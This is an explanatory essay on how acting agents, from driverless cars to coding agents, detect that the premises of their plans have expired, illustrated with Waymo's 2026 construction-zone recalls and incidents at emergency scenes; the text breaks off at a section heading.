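# How acting agents detect that the premises of their plan have expired

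## What a plan takes for granted and how it goes out of date

A plan is a series of steps that an agent, a person or a machine, intends to take to reach a goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually separate planning, which settles what to do and under what conditions, from acting. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Traverso (2025) describes acting as including choosing which steps to execute, deciding how and when to execute them, monitoring the execution and reacting to events. An agent has to monitor because it based its plan on facts it learned earlier, and those facts can change before it acts.

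Suppose a man sets out at five o'clock to post a parcel. He plans to cut through the park and reach the post office before the counter closes at half past. His plan works only if the park gate is open, the counter keeps its usual hours and the parcel is in his bag. Each of these is a premise, a fact about the world that must hold for the plan to work. At ten past five, before he reaches the gate, a keeper locks it. The premise that the gate is open has now expired, meaning that it was true when he made the plan and has since become false. Locking the gate doesn't change what the man believes, so he keeps walking towards it until he sees that it is locked, somebody phones to tell him, or he thinks to check.

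The words "the rest of" matter in that definition. Once he is through the park, the keeper can lock the gate without harming the plan at all. So if an agent makes a plan at time *t*₀ and the time is now *t*, a fact *p* is an expired premise when *p* was true at *t*₀, is false at *t*, and the steps still to come need *p*. (Nobody could write out every such *p* for even a short walk, which is a problem in its own right.)

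An agent's world model is everything it currently takes to be true of its surroundings, whether stored, sensed or inferred. Albus (1994), in *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design*, a blueprint for robot control from a US government laboratory, called it the system's "best estimate of objective reality". He divided its contents into knowledge the system has before it acts and knowledge it gains from sensing while it acts. His design also listed each task's premises in advance, as enabling conditions, which must hold for the task to begin or continue, and disabling conditions, which interrupt it, with an emergency procedure for each. "World model" can also mean a model of how an environment behaves when an agent acts on it. *EvoBelief* (2026), a method for agents built on language models, uses the term that way and keeps the picture of the present situation separate.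 Albus's sense is the useful one for detecting expired premises, because knowing how gates work does not help the man find out whether this one is locked.

### The parts of a driverless car

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driver. Much of the public detail about how these systems are built comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Its descriptions are partly advertising, so they are better evidence of what the parts are than of how well they work.

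The car has a prior map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals, before it sees the road. Waymo (2020) explained in a handbook for the public that staff drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, builds a three-dimensional picture. The company turns this into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signal positions, and tests it before the fleet gets it. Waymo compared the map to memory. At a junction, the car can tell from the map that a vehicle on the side road has a stop sign. This is useful, but it means the car is relying on a sign it may not be able to see.

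According to Waymo's undated overview of its system, its cars sense their current surroundings with lidar, radar and cameras. Radar measures an object's distance and speed and works in rain and fog, and Waymo's Jaguar cars have 29 cameras. Software identifies the objects in the sensor data and matches the scene to the map to locate the car. A prediction component then estimates the paths other road users may take, and a planner chooses the car's trajectory, speed and lane.

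The planner works from the world model, not directly from the road. The model combines information that goes out of date at very different rates: a lane line that a mapping team recorded months ago, a cyclist that the lidar detected a moment ago, and a guess about where the cyclist will be in three seconds.

Two further parts lie partly or wholly outside the car. The first is fleet routing, which decides which roads the cars use. Waymo said in 2020 that a car that finds a changed road can reroute itself and share the information with the operations centre and the other cars in real time. Waymo tells its riders to expect an occasional longer route for such reasons. The company can also make a routing decision for every car at once, as it did when it stopped all freeway driving in the United States in November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving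 cars*).

Remote assistance is advice or instructions from a human at a distance to a car that still drives itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. The car sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close, and a person looks at the camera feeds and answers. The person may also propose a path. The car keeps sensing while it waits and can reject the advice. These people do not monitor the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond to requests that the car initiates, and about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A car that has detected nothing wrong will therefore usually get no help.

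### A software agent in the same terms

A current software agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user.

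The tools that read files and run searches are this agent's sensors, and the tools that write files are its steering and brakes. The language model is the planner. Its world model consists of the text in the prompt, called its context, and what it retained from training, which, like a prior map, was made earlier. Asking the user a question is the closest equivalent to remote assistance.

Unlike a car, whose cameras run all the time, a software agent reads a file once and then works from the copy. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that OpenAI can reuse computation it has already done. The text of a file that the agent read at its third step is therefore still in the prompt, unchanged, at its sixtieth, even if a colleague has since rewritten the file. Codex appends a new message when its permissions or working folder change, but in the basic loop a colleague's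 edit adds nothing to the prompt until a tool reads the file again. Stale context is text, tool results or memories that an agent still uses after the facts they describe have changed.

The model can only take in a limited amount of text, so when a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a summary. The summary could easily keep a fact but lose the record of when the agent learned it.

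### What an expired premise is not

A plan can run into trouble for reasons other than an expired premise, and an agent that mistakes another problem for an expired premise will repair the wrong thing.

Some premises were false from the start. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists conditions that together could lead to such a collision, including a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. As far as the filing shows, the alley had not changed and the map had always been wrong. Similarly, a model may plan its code around a function that the library never had.

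Logicians also separate these two situations. Lecture slides by Nebel, Wölfl and Hué describe belief update as the right operation when the old picture was correct and the new information records a change in the world. Belief revision corrects or fills in a picture of a world that has stayed the same. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 2009), a chapter first printed in the early 1990s, makes this distinction. It can affect which route a car takes. Suppose the car's world model records that a crew has closed exactly one of two ramps, A or B, but not which one. The car then learns that A is closed. If this fills in the existing picture, B must be open and the car can use it. If it means that a crew has *just now* closed A, the earlier closure may have been B, and both ramps could be shut.

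Prior maps blur the line a little between premises that expired and premises that were false from the start. If a city closes a ramp on Monday and a car computes a route on Tuesday from Sunday's map, then strictly, the premise that the ramp is open was false before the trip began. But it was true when the map was made, and the car has to discover the closure just as it would if the ramp had closed mid-trip. It is more sensible to date the plan from the map and count the premise as expired.

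In a sensor error, the premise still holds but the reading is wrong. Dirt on a lens might make a working traffic light look dark. Waymo (2026) says that raindrops, grime and ice cause trouble for ordinary car cameras, and describes cleaning systems for its own, with lidar and radar as backup when a camera's view is limited. Neither lidar nor radar would recover the colour of a light, however. In software, a search tool may time out and return an empty list, so the agent wrongly concludes that nothing uses a certain function and deletes it. The remedy is to look again or use another way of checking. Changing the map or the plan would make things worse.

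An agent may also face a kind of situation it never met in training. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed like this. Waymo called the arrangement exceptionally rare, which doesn't mean it was absent from training, but the difficulty is of the same type because the system misjudged what was in front of it and no stored fact had lapsed. A coding agent can have a similar problem with a company's private configuration language if the first of two conflicting lines takes effect, whereas in familiar formats the last one does. The agent can misjudge the effect of the file even if it reads every line correctly and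 rereads it many times.

Finally, many of the facts that change are ones the agent never needed. A crew might dig up a side street that is not on the car's route, or somebody might correct the spelling in a project's introduction while an agent is repairing the project's date parser. Even when the agent observes such changes correctly, it should carry on, because it would get very little done if it stopped for all of them. Which facts it needs depends on the plan, however, so the side street starts to matter as soon as the car considers a detour along it.

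### From mismatch to action

*Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) defines monitoring as sensing with an intention to respond. Between the sensing and the response an agent has four things to do:

1. Notice a mismatch between its world model and what it now senses or receives.
2. Work out which premise the mismatch touches, if it touches any.
3. Decide whether the plan still stands.
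4. Act. This may mean carrying on, changing the plan, looking again or asking a human. It may also mean a fallback, which is what an agent does when it can no longer trust its plan, such as slowing, stopping or pulling over.

Robotics researchers have divided the work similarly. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), a monitoring routine compares the effects the planner expected from the latest action with the actual state of the environment and records any discrepancy. A separate routine decides how to respond. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, also treats monitoring and choosing a response as separate jobs.

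Working out which premise is in doubt deserves more attention than it gets, though it is not a new idea. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) reviews work on goal-driven autonomy, in which an agent that detects a mismatch first generates an explanation, including hidden facts that might account for it. The planning agent in *Ego2World* (2026), a simulated test built from cooking videos, uses the reported cause of a failed step to find which of the remaining steps are affected. It keeps what it has finished and replans the rest. It also rechecks any object it needs but has not seen for a set number of steps, treating the age of an observation as enough reason to doubt it.

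Changes can also help an agent. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) covers changes that make parts of a plan unnecessary, so the agent can drop those parts without replanning. For example, a coding agent might find that a colleague has already fixed the bug it planned to fix.

A car is driving on a freeway at night, and its route leaves by the next ramp. The prior map shows the ramp as open, but an hour ago a road crew put cones across the entrance and set up a sign. The car should detect the cones, connect them with the ramp on its route, give up that exit, and continue to the following one. Any one of these steps can fail while the others work.

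If noticing fails, perhaps because a truck hides the sign and the software classifies the cones as roadside clutter, the car drives up the ramp. The later parts of the system all work correctly and would have rerouted the car at once if a mismatch had been detected.

The software can also detect every cone but assign them to the wrong lane. It treats the right-hand lane of the freeway as closed, so leaving by the ramp looks prudent. Although the decision is reasonable given that belief and the steering is accurate, the car ends up in the work zone.

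In another version, the car correctly registers the ramp as closed, but a vehicle is coming up fast behind it, and the planner gives so much weight to avoiding that vehicle that it takes the ramp anyway. Waymo described a similar error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on its cars that entered freeway construction zones. The company cited wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, as well as failing to recognise the zone.

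Acting can also fail on its own. For example, the car rightly abandons the ramp but then stops in a lane where the traffic behind it is moving at 65 miles an hour.

In three of these cases a bystander would see the same thing, a car among cones. An engineer who knew only that could not tell whether to retrain the detector, correct how the software assigns cones to lanes, or change how the planner weighs a closure against other dangers. Tests of software agents have begun to separate the steps for this reason. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, uses one set of questions to test whether a model detects that an old belief is out of date, and another to test whether it applies the new state in what it does next.

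Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, found comparable failures in simulated tasks where something changes partway, such as the price of a flight. Models often kept repeating their old tool calls after the change. Sometimes they noticed that a call had failed but mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault, and so tried the wrong repair. They also tended to stop once a repair step had succeeded, without checking that the whole task now worked. The car on the freeway could make that last mistake too, because its detour assumes that the next ramp is open, and the crew that closed the first ramp may have closed that one as well.

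## Construction zones, closed lanes and detours

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. These are real cases of the night-time ramp example described above. The fullest public account of them is the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA on 17 June and amended on 2 July. A recall of this kind consists of a legal notice and a software update, and this one covered 3,871 cars, all owned by Waymo.

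### Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo described the Phoenix construction zones as pre-planned, so in principle it could have routed its cars away from the ramps before they set off. The cars could also have learned of the closures from the signs at the ramps, but according to the filing they did not recognise the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". That wording suggests that news of planned closures had not been reaching the fleet reliably.

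The five entries on a single day also expose a limit on what cars can learn from each other. Waymo has said that a car that finds a changed road can share the information with the rest of the fleet, but a car that does not recognise a closure has nothing to share. The next car arrives with the same map and the same software. (The filing gives no locations, so the five cars may have used different ramps.)

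Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April, without waiting for more incidents a week later. He added that Waymo does not say whether it started then.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. That month, Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a ride on Highway 101 when the car reached a construction zone. It "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to Slade's account in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), and police followed it. Slade recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began near where all the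 lanes merged.

A passenger cannot tell what the software detected, but a car at a merge has to avoid other vehicles, which fits one of the explanations Waymo later gave. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

### Two causes of the same behaviour

Waymo gave two causes for the entries. One, failing to recognise the construction zone, is a failure at the first of the four steps, noticing a mismatch. The other, ranking other freeway hazards above the zone, is a failure at the third step, deciding whether the plan still stands, because the closure is in the car's world model and the car enters anyway.

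Waymo mentioned only recognition for Phoenix, but for the Bay Area it gave both causes, joined by "and/or", so it is unclear how each of the seven cars failed. Waymo also left the field for describing the cause on NHTSA's form blank in both versions.

In the Bay Area, the car presumably detected the two cones it steered between. If the problem was recognition, the car probably failed to recognize that the row of cones meant the lane behind it was closed. Better cameras would not necessarily fix that.

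It is hard to tell the two causes apart from outside because a planner may weigh them together. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability the software gives to the lane being closed, *C* the cost it attaches to driving in a closed lane, and *H* the cost of staying where it is, perhaps because a truck is merging into its path. The car enters the coned lane when

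*p* × *C* < *H*.

Suppose *H* is 20, so the car goes in when *p* × *C* is below 20. If *C* is 100 but the software gives a closure only a 10% probability, the product is 10 and the car goes in because of a recognition failure. If the software is 95% sure of the closure but *C* is only 15, the product is about 14 and the car goes in because of the ranking. If *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 35, the product is 17.5, and engineers could have kept the car out by raising either number. Waymo's "and/or" would fit this third case well.

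The fixes differ, though. Better detection does little for a planner that penalizes closed lanes too lightly. But with a higher penalty, a car with mediocre detection may mistake an open lane for a closed one because of a few cones left on the shoulder, and stay in the path of the merging truck.

### The June remedy

In the June version of the report, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. The amended version filed with NHTSA on 2 July lists four software changes and two operational changes.

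| Change | Type | Step it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Software | Noticing |
| Construction zones ranked more appropriately against other freeway hazards | Software | Deciding |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | Software | Acting |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in such a zone | Software | Noticing and acting |
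| Better identification of pre-planned zones, and measures against entering them | Operations | Noticing, before the car arrives |
| More remote assistance for a car that has entered a zone | Operations | Acting |

The changes to recognition and ranking address the two causes directly. Most of the others allow for a car entering a construction zone anyway. Slowing down requires only that the car *may* be in one. This is sensible because slowing unnecessarily loses a little time and perhaps annoys the driver behind, but speeding through a real zone could kill somebody. The extra remote assistance is useful only if the car or somebody at Waymo first detects that it has entered. The list doesn't include the second step, working out which lane a row of cones closes, although Waymo may count that as recognition.

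Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after restricting them. By 29 June every car in its fleet that could drive without a human had the update. The return seems to have been gradual, since Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still reported it as a new development on 29 July. The filing does not give the rate at which the cars recognised construction zones before or after the update.

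### Closed lanes again in the autumn

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, 26E086. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Citing the recall documents, Rivers reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

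Waymo updated its software again between those two groups. The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). A few days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that had been coned off for construction.

Press accounts disagree about the date of those last entries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, and that another Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 the next day. If Potter's date is right, the Burlingame cars entered before the update and are not evidence against it. The recall report's date of 9 November is better to use because Waymo had to give it to a federal regulator.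 It also fits Rivers's chronology, in which three cars entered a construction zone the day before the traffic break and California acted quickly afterwards. There could conceivably have been two groups of three cars, one on each date, but three cars would still have entered closed lanes after the update.

California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, in an order that became public on 17 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, found an "imminent hazard to public safety" in the "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers and equipment present. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported that the DMV complained that the Highway 101 entry happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. To return, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence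 that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has given no timeline, according to Potter.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere it offered them, which Aguilar Prieto listed as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on surface streets continued. Freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car also continued, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

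Staying off freeways was also the interim remedy for the recall. Rivers reported that at the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

Keeping the cars off freeways is a crude interim remedy, but it would have worked in all 24 reported cases, because the cars would not have had to detect which freeway lanes were open.

### What the recurrence shows about the June remedy

The June remedy was not enough. All of Waymo's driverless cars had it by 29 June, and production cars receive the latest software, so the cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn were almost certainly running that software or a newer version. The changes Waymo made after Phoenix were not enough either, since the Bay Area entries followed within a month. The update of 6 November was also insufficient, since the last three entries came only three days later.

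Koopman had made this complaint in June, pointing out that Waymo had also kept operating after quick fixes for flooded roads and stopped school buses, and then had more incidents and recalls. The autumn entries strengthen his case. They are arguably more worrying than the earlier ones, because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for over a month before returning in June and had addressed both causes it had identified.

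The published counts are not enough to tell whether the remedy *reduced* the rate of entries, because they don't include how many closures the cars passed. There were 13 reported entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. To use invented totals, if the cars passed 1,000 closures in each period, the entry rate barely changed, from 1.3% to 1.1%, but if they passed 10,000 in the autumn, it fell to 0.11%. The real totals depend on how much the cars drove on freeways, how often they did so at night, when crews tend to close lanes, and how long Waymo's spring restrictions lasted.

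The entries also came in clusters. All 13 spring entries fell on three days, and the seven Bay Area cars may have met the same arrangement of cones with the same software. If so, they are closer to one repeated failure than to seven separate ones, and a comparison between the seasons would rest on a handful of independent events.

It is also unclear which step failed in the autumn. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]", attributing it to the DMV but linking it to the recall report. Improper recognition is a failure to notice, but a car could fail to avoid a closed lane because it didn't notice the closure, made the wrong decision or didn't carry out the right one. The old fault may have survived the June update, or the update may have fixed it for the layouts seen in Phoenix and the Bay Area but not for others. An engineer with the cars' logs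 could tell which of these happened, but the public can't.

One part of the problem persisted, at least according to the descriptions of the two recalls. In a letter acknowledging the June recall, NHTSA (2026) said the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo described the November recall very similarly, saying that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it.

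Continuing along a closed lane is in some ways harder to excuse than entering it. A car at the start of a closure may have a second or two to interpret a few cones, but once inside it passes more cones, and perhaps workers and parked machinery, each of which is further evidence that the lane is closed. The June changes to speed and remote assistance were meant to address this problem. Waymo has not said how fast the autumn cars drove inside the closures or whether any requested remote assistance, so the changes may have limited the danger without preventing the entries.

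To show with 95% confidence that its next remedy keeps a car's chance of entering a closure below one in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row with no entry. If the chance of entry is *q* each time and the closures are independent, the chance of passing *n* of them without an entry is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *q* is 0.001 and *n* is 3,000. Repeated passes of the same cones would count for much less because they aren't independent. Simulation could supply large numbers of closures quickly, but only in arrangements that somebody has thought to simulate, and the autumn entries are a reason to doubt that Waymo had thought of enough of them. Tests with a specialist in the car are slower but expose the software to the closures that road crews actually set up.

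### Earlier cases and a failed detour

In 2021, a driverless Waymo car carrying Joel Johnson, who filmed his rides, needed to turn right onto a road in Chandler, Arizona, where cones closed one lane. The car stopped at the turn. It later moved off and stopped again in the road, then drove away from Waymo's roadside crew when they arrived to take over. Waymo said afterwards that the car had detected an unusual situation and asked for help, and that its remote staff had given incorrect guidance.

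The Chandler car detected the cones but had trouble deciding what to do about them, and the people who were supposed to help made it worse. This was almost the opposite of what happened in Phoenix in 2026, where the cars drove past the signs without hesitating. A Waymo engineer who looked only at the Chandler car might have concluded that cones confused the software too easily, and made it less cautious.

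A failure in August 2023 looks more like the freeway entries. A car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, drove into concrete that a road crew had just poured and got stuck. According to the city's public works department, cones and workers with flags marked off the site. The prior map would have shown an ordinary street, which was correct until the crew arrived. The problem is therefore not unique to Waymo, though this incident is not enough to tell which company handles closures better.

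At a detour, a car has to abandon its planned path, as it would at a closure, and also find the temporary one, which may cross painted lines or use a lane that normally carries traffic the other way. In June 2024 a police officer in Phoenix pulled over an empty Waymo that had been driving in an oncoming lane. Waymo said the car had encountered inconsistent construction signs and spent about 30 seconds on the wrong side of the road.

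By Waymo's account, the car changed its path in response to the construction signs, so the software was not simply following the prior map. It replaced a premise about the old lane with a false one about the new lane. A test that checked only whether the car had noticed the construction might have counted this as a success. A car that must ignore some painted lines to follow a detour correctly also loses one of the cues it would normally use to detect that it is on the wrong side.

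### Collisions, injuries and crash rates

Waymo's first reply to its critics is that the autumn closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported none in the 13 spring events either. Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety. If each of the 24 entries had the same independent chance of a collision, that chance could be as high as 12% and still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with no collisions. For the 11 autumn entries alone, the figure is 24%. The true risk may be far lower. However, cars that enter together share the same conditions, so the record contains less information than these figures assume.

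According to Waymo's current figures, its cars also have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. Potter reports that these figures cover the company's rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the car. Serious crashes are rare enough that a few more or fewer can noticeably change such a figure, but a difference this large would be hard to attribute to chance.

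Waymo produces the comparison itself, from its own mileage and from crash reports that it and other companies must file with the government. The result is still worth taking seriously, because Waymo's researchers have published their methods and outsiders can check much of the crash data. However, the comparison that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025, which covered 56.7 million miles, was limited to surface streets. Freeway trips for the public began only late that year, so even a total that now includes them would consist mostly of miles on slower roads. A fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle freeway closures badly.

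A crash rate also leaves out every time a car enters a closed lane without hitting anything. The DMV's complaint was about workers, vehicles and equipment in the cars' path, who are in danger even when no car hits them. To answer that complaint, Waymo would need to compare how often its cars and human drivers enter a coned-off lane, per closure passed. Human drivers do this too, some of them while drunk or looking at a phone. If they turned out to do it more often than Waymo's cars, that would count in the company's favour, but it would not explain why the cars kept doing it after three rounds of fixes.

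## Emergency scenes and police directing traffic

When a police officer starts directing traffic at a junction, the premise that the lights govern the junction expires. A driver who goes on green against the officer's raised hand is in the wrong. Unlike at a lane closure, the road itself hasn't changed. The lanes, signs and lights are all where the prior map has them, and the lights usually keep working.

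The software has to infer who is in charge of a street from signs that are often ambiguous. A person waving an arm at the kerb may be an officer, a road worker or somebody hailing a robotaxi. A parked fire engine may mean there is a fire, or that the crew has stopped for lunch. Tape and flares are clearer, but responders put them down in a hurry, wherever they are needed. A hose across a lane is both an obstacle and a sign that firefighters have taken over the street. A car that treats it only as an obstacle may look for a way round it that leads further into the scene.

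Instructions at these scenes also go out of date faster than lane closures marked by cones. An officer's "stop" may last 20 seconds, whereas a lane that is coned off at nine o'clock is probably still closed at ten past.

A stopped school bus is about the easiest case of temporary authority, because its flashing red lights and stop arm are standard equipment with a fixed legal meaning, but Waymo's cars have had trouble with it. The Austin Chronicle reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, complained in November 2025 of 19 illegal passes that school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district found that violations continued after Waymo updated its software. A year later NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed, and according to Claims Journal most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.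 Hand signals ought to be harder to handle because they don't rely on standard equipment.

### San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's fire department complained about driverless cars throughout 2022 and 2023, while Cruise and Waymo were expanding there, and logged dozens of cases of cars getting in its crews' way. In January 2023, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to stop it driving over their hoses. California let both companies expand paid service that August despite the department's objections. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi business and Waymo has replaced its software many times, so these complaints show that the problem is old, but not how often it happens now.

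The best-documented recent case is from Austin, where a shooting near a beer garden on West Sixth Street early on 1 March 2026 killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15 others. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. An emergency medical commander told city committees that about eight minutes after the call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route.

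Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of the car, which had been picking up a passenger nearby and was stopped sideways in the road, partway through a U-turn. A police officer scanned a code on its side to reach Waymo's specialists and got in after about 30 seconds. The officer took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, and city officials said it did not affect patient care.

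If the software had detected that the street ahead was no longer open to ordinary traffic, the U-turn was a sensible new plan and the only failure was in carrying it out. But the car could equally have been making a routine turn as it left the pickup, without having detected the emergency.

A second, more informative blockage occurred minutes later. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars stood in a line at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. According to The Austin Chronicle, firefighters and police tried to direct the cars south with hand signals for several minutes, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

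William White, an Austin police lieutenant, told the committees that driverless cars obey traffic signals more than the officers directing traffic. By his account, the cars keep following the signals after officers have taken over. This doesn't fully explain the Guadalupe incident, because a car that was obeying the light would have left at the first green. Perhaps the software detected the sirens and flashing lights, stopped treating green as permission to go, and then could not interpret the officers' gestures. In that case, the cars detected that the old rule had lapsed but had no new one to follow, so they still blocked the ambulances behind them. Other explanations are possible, such as a blocked car at the front of the line. Waymo gave the city a detailed account of the night but kept it confidential.

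White's description fits other scenes better. Austin officials reported the same trouble at road closures and large events, where officers often direct traffic by hand, and White said it dated back to July 2023. In October 2025, a Waymo drove into the scene of a fire, backed over a hose and remained stuck there after the hose filled with pressurised water.

### What the incident counts leave out

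By the end of April 2026, Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents involving driverless cars since 2023. The total includes collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that did not follow police directions, whether or not they interfered with an emergency. People submit the reports and nobody independently verifies them, so some may be mistaken. Many incidents surely never reach the dashboard. Submissions may also have risen after the shooting because more people had heard of the problem.

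Like the closed-lane counts, the total is given without the miles driven or the number of scenes the cars passed without trouble. People don't file reports on uneventful encounters, such as a robotaxi pulling over for a fire engine.

In March 2026, police, fire and emergency officials met privately with federal officials at NHTSA. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* drew on an audio recording of the meeting, in which one fire official called Waymo's cars a safety issue for both crews and victims. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, described "backsliding of some things that had improved" and said the cars were committing more traffic violations. Officials from Austin also thought the cars' performance was getting worse. Waymo replied that feedback from first responders had led to improvements, and said it had trained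 more than 35,000 of them in person.

Carroll's department deals with these cars week after week and would probably notice if an old problem returned, which a single total like Austin's cannot show. But a problem can also seem to return because the fleet has grown, even if the software stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car ignores police tape once in every million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 3,000 miles a month in one city, covers 900,000 miles in a quarter, so the city should expect 0.9 cases. The chance of no cases is *e*^(−0.9), or about 41%, and if none occurred, officials could easily conclude that Waymo had fixed the problem. If the fleet then grows to 1,000 cars, they should expect nine cases in the next quarter.

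The officials may still be right. They may have seen individual cars behave worse, and software updates do sometimes break things that used to work. Waymo could help settle the question by publishing its miles by city and month, and the number of times its cars came across an active scene.

Ambulance crews, however, are affected by the total number of blockages, not the rate per mile. If better software halves that rate while the fleet grows tenfold, crews will meet five times as many blocked streets. A city deciding whether robotaxis hinder its emergency services should divide the blockages by the number of emergency calls, which it already records. An engineer deciding whether the software has improved needs to divide them by miles driven or by emergency scenes encountered.

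### The regulator's letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what the agency called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. NHTSA (2026) listed cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when no part has broken but the system's design is inadequate for the situations it meets. He also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

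The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* described Waymo as the obvious target because it was running driverless cars in 11 American cities. The agency often opens formal safety investigations into similar concerns, but it had not opened one into this issue.

Morrison is right about how common the scenes are, at least for a fleet. Suppose a car passes one active emergency scene every 10,000 miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would pass about one a year and might well consider it unusual. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would pass 300 a week. If its software handled 98% of them properly, it would still fail six times a week across a handful of cities, and the fire chiefs in those cities share information with each other.

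A developer could fairly answer that although emergency scenes are common, each one differs in details such as how the vehicles are parked, and hardly any look like Sixth Street on the night of the shooting. Discussing Austin, Philip Koopman told Axios that people are remarkably good at muddling through novel situations, and that machine learning is at its worst in them. This explains why the problem is hard, but it also supports Morrison's point, because a company that expects 300 unfamiliar scenes a week has to design for them.

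Morrison asked developers to prioritize the problem and said the agency would hold meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Waymo declined to comment to Axios, and neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published the developers' responses. The closest public response is the software update in Waymo's November recall on manual traffic control.

In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the release that accompanied the letter, NHTSA also said it had begun work on performance standards for driverless cars. American law requires such standards to be objective, so a test should give the same result whoever runs it. That is manageable for braking distance, but a test of hand signals would have to specify the gesture, the uniform, the lighting and the officer's position, and a car could then pass by handling only that arrangement.

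### The TÜV SÜD evaluation

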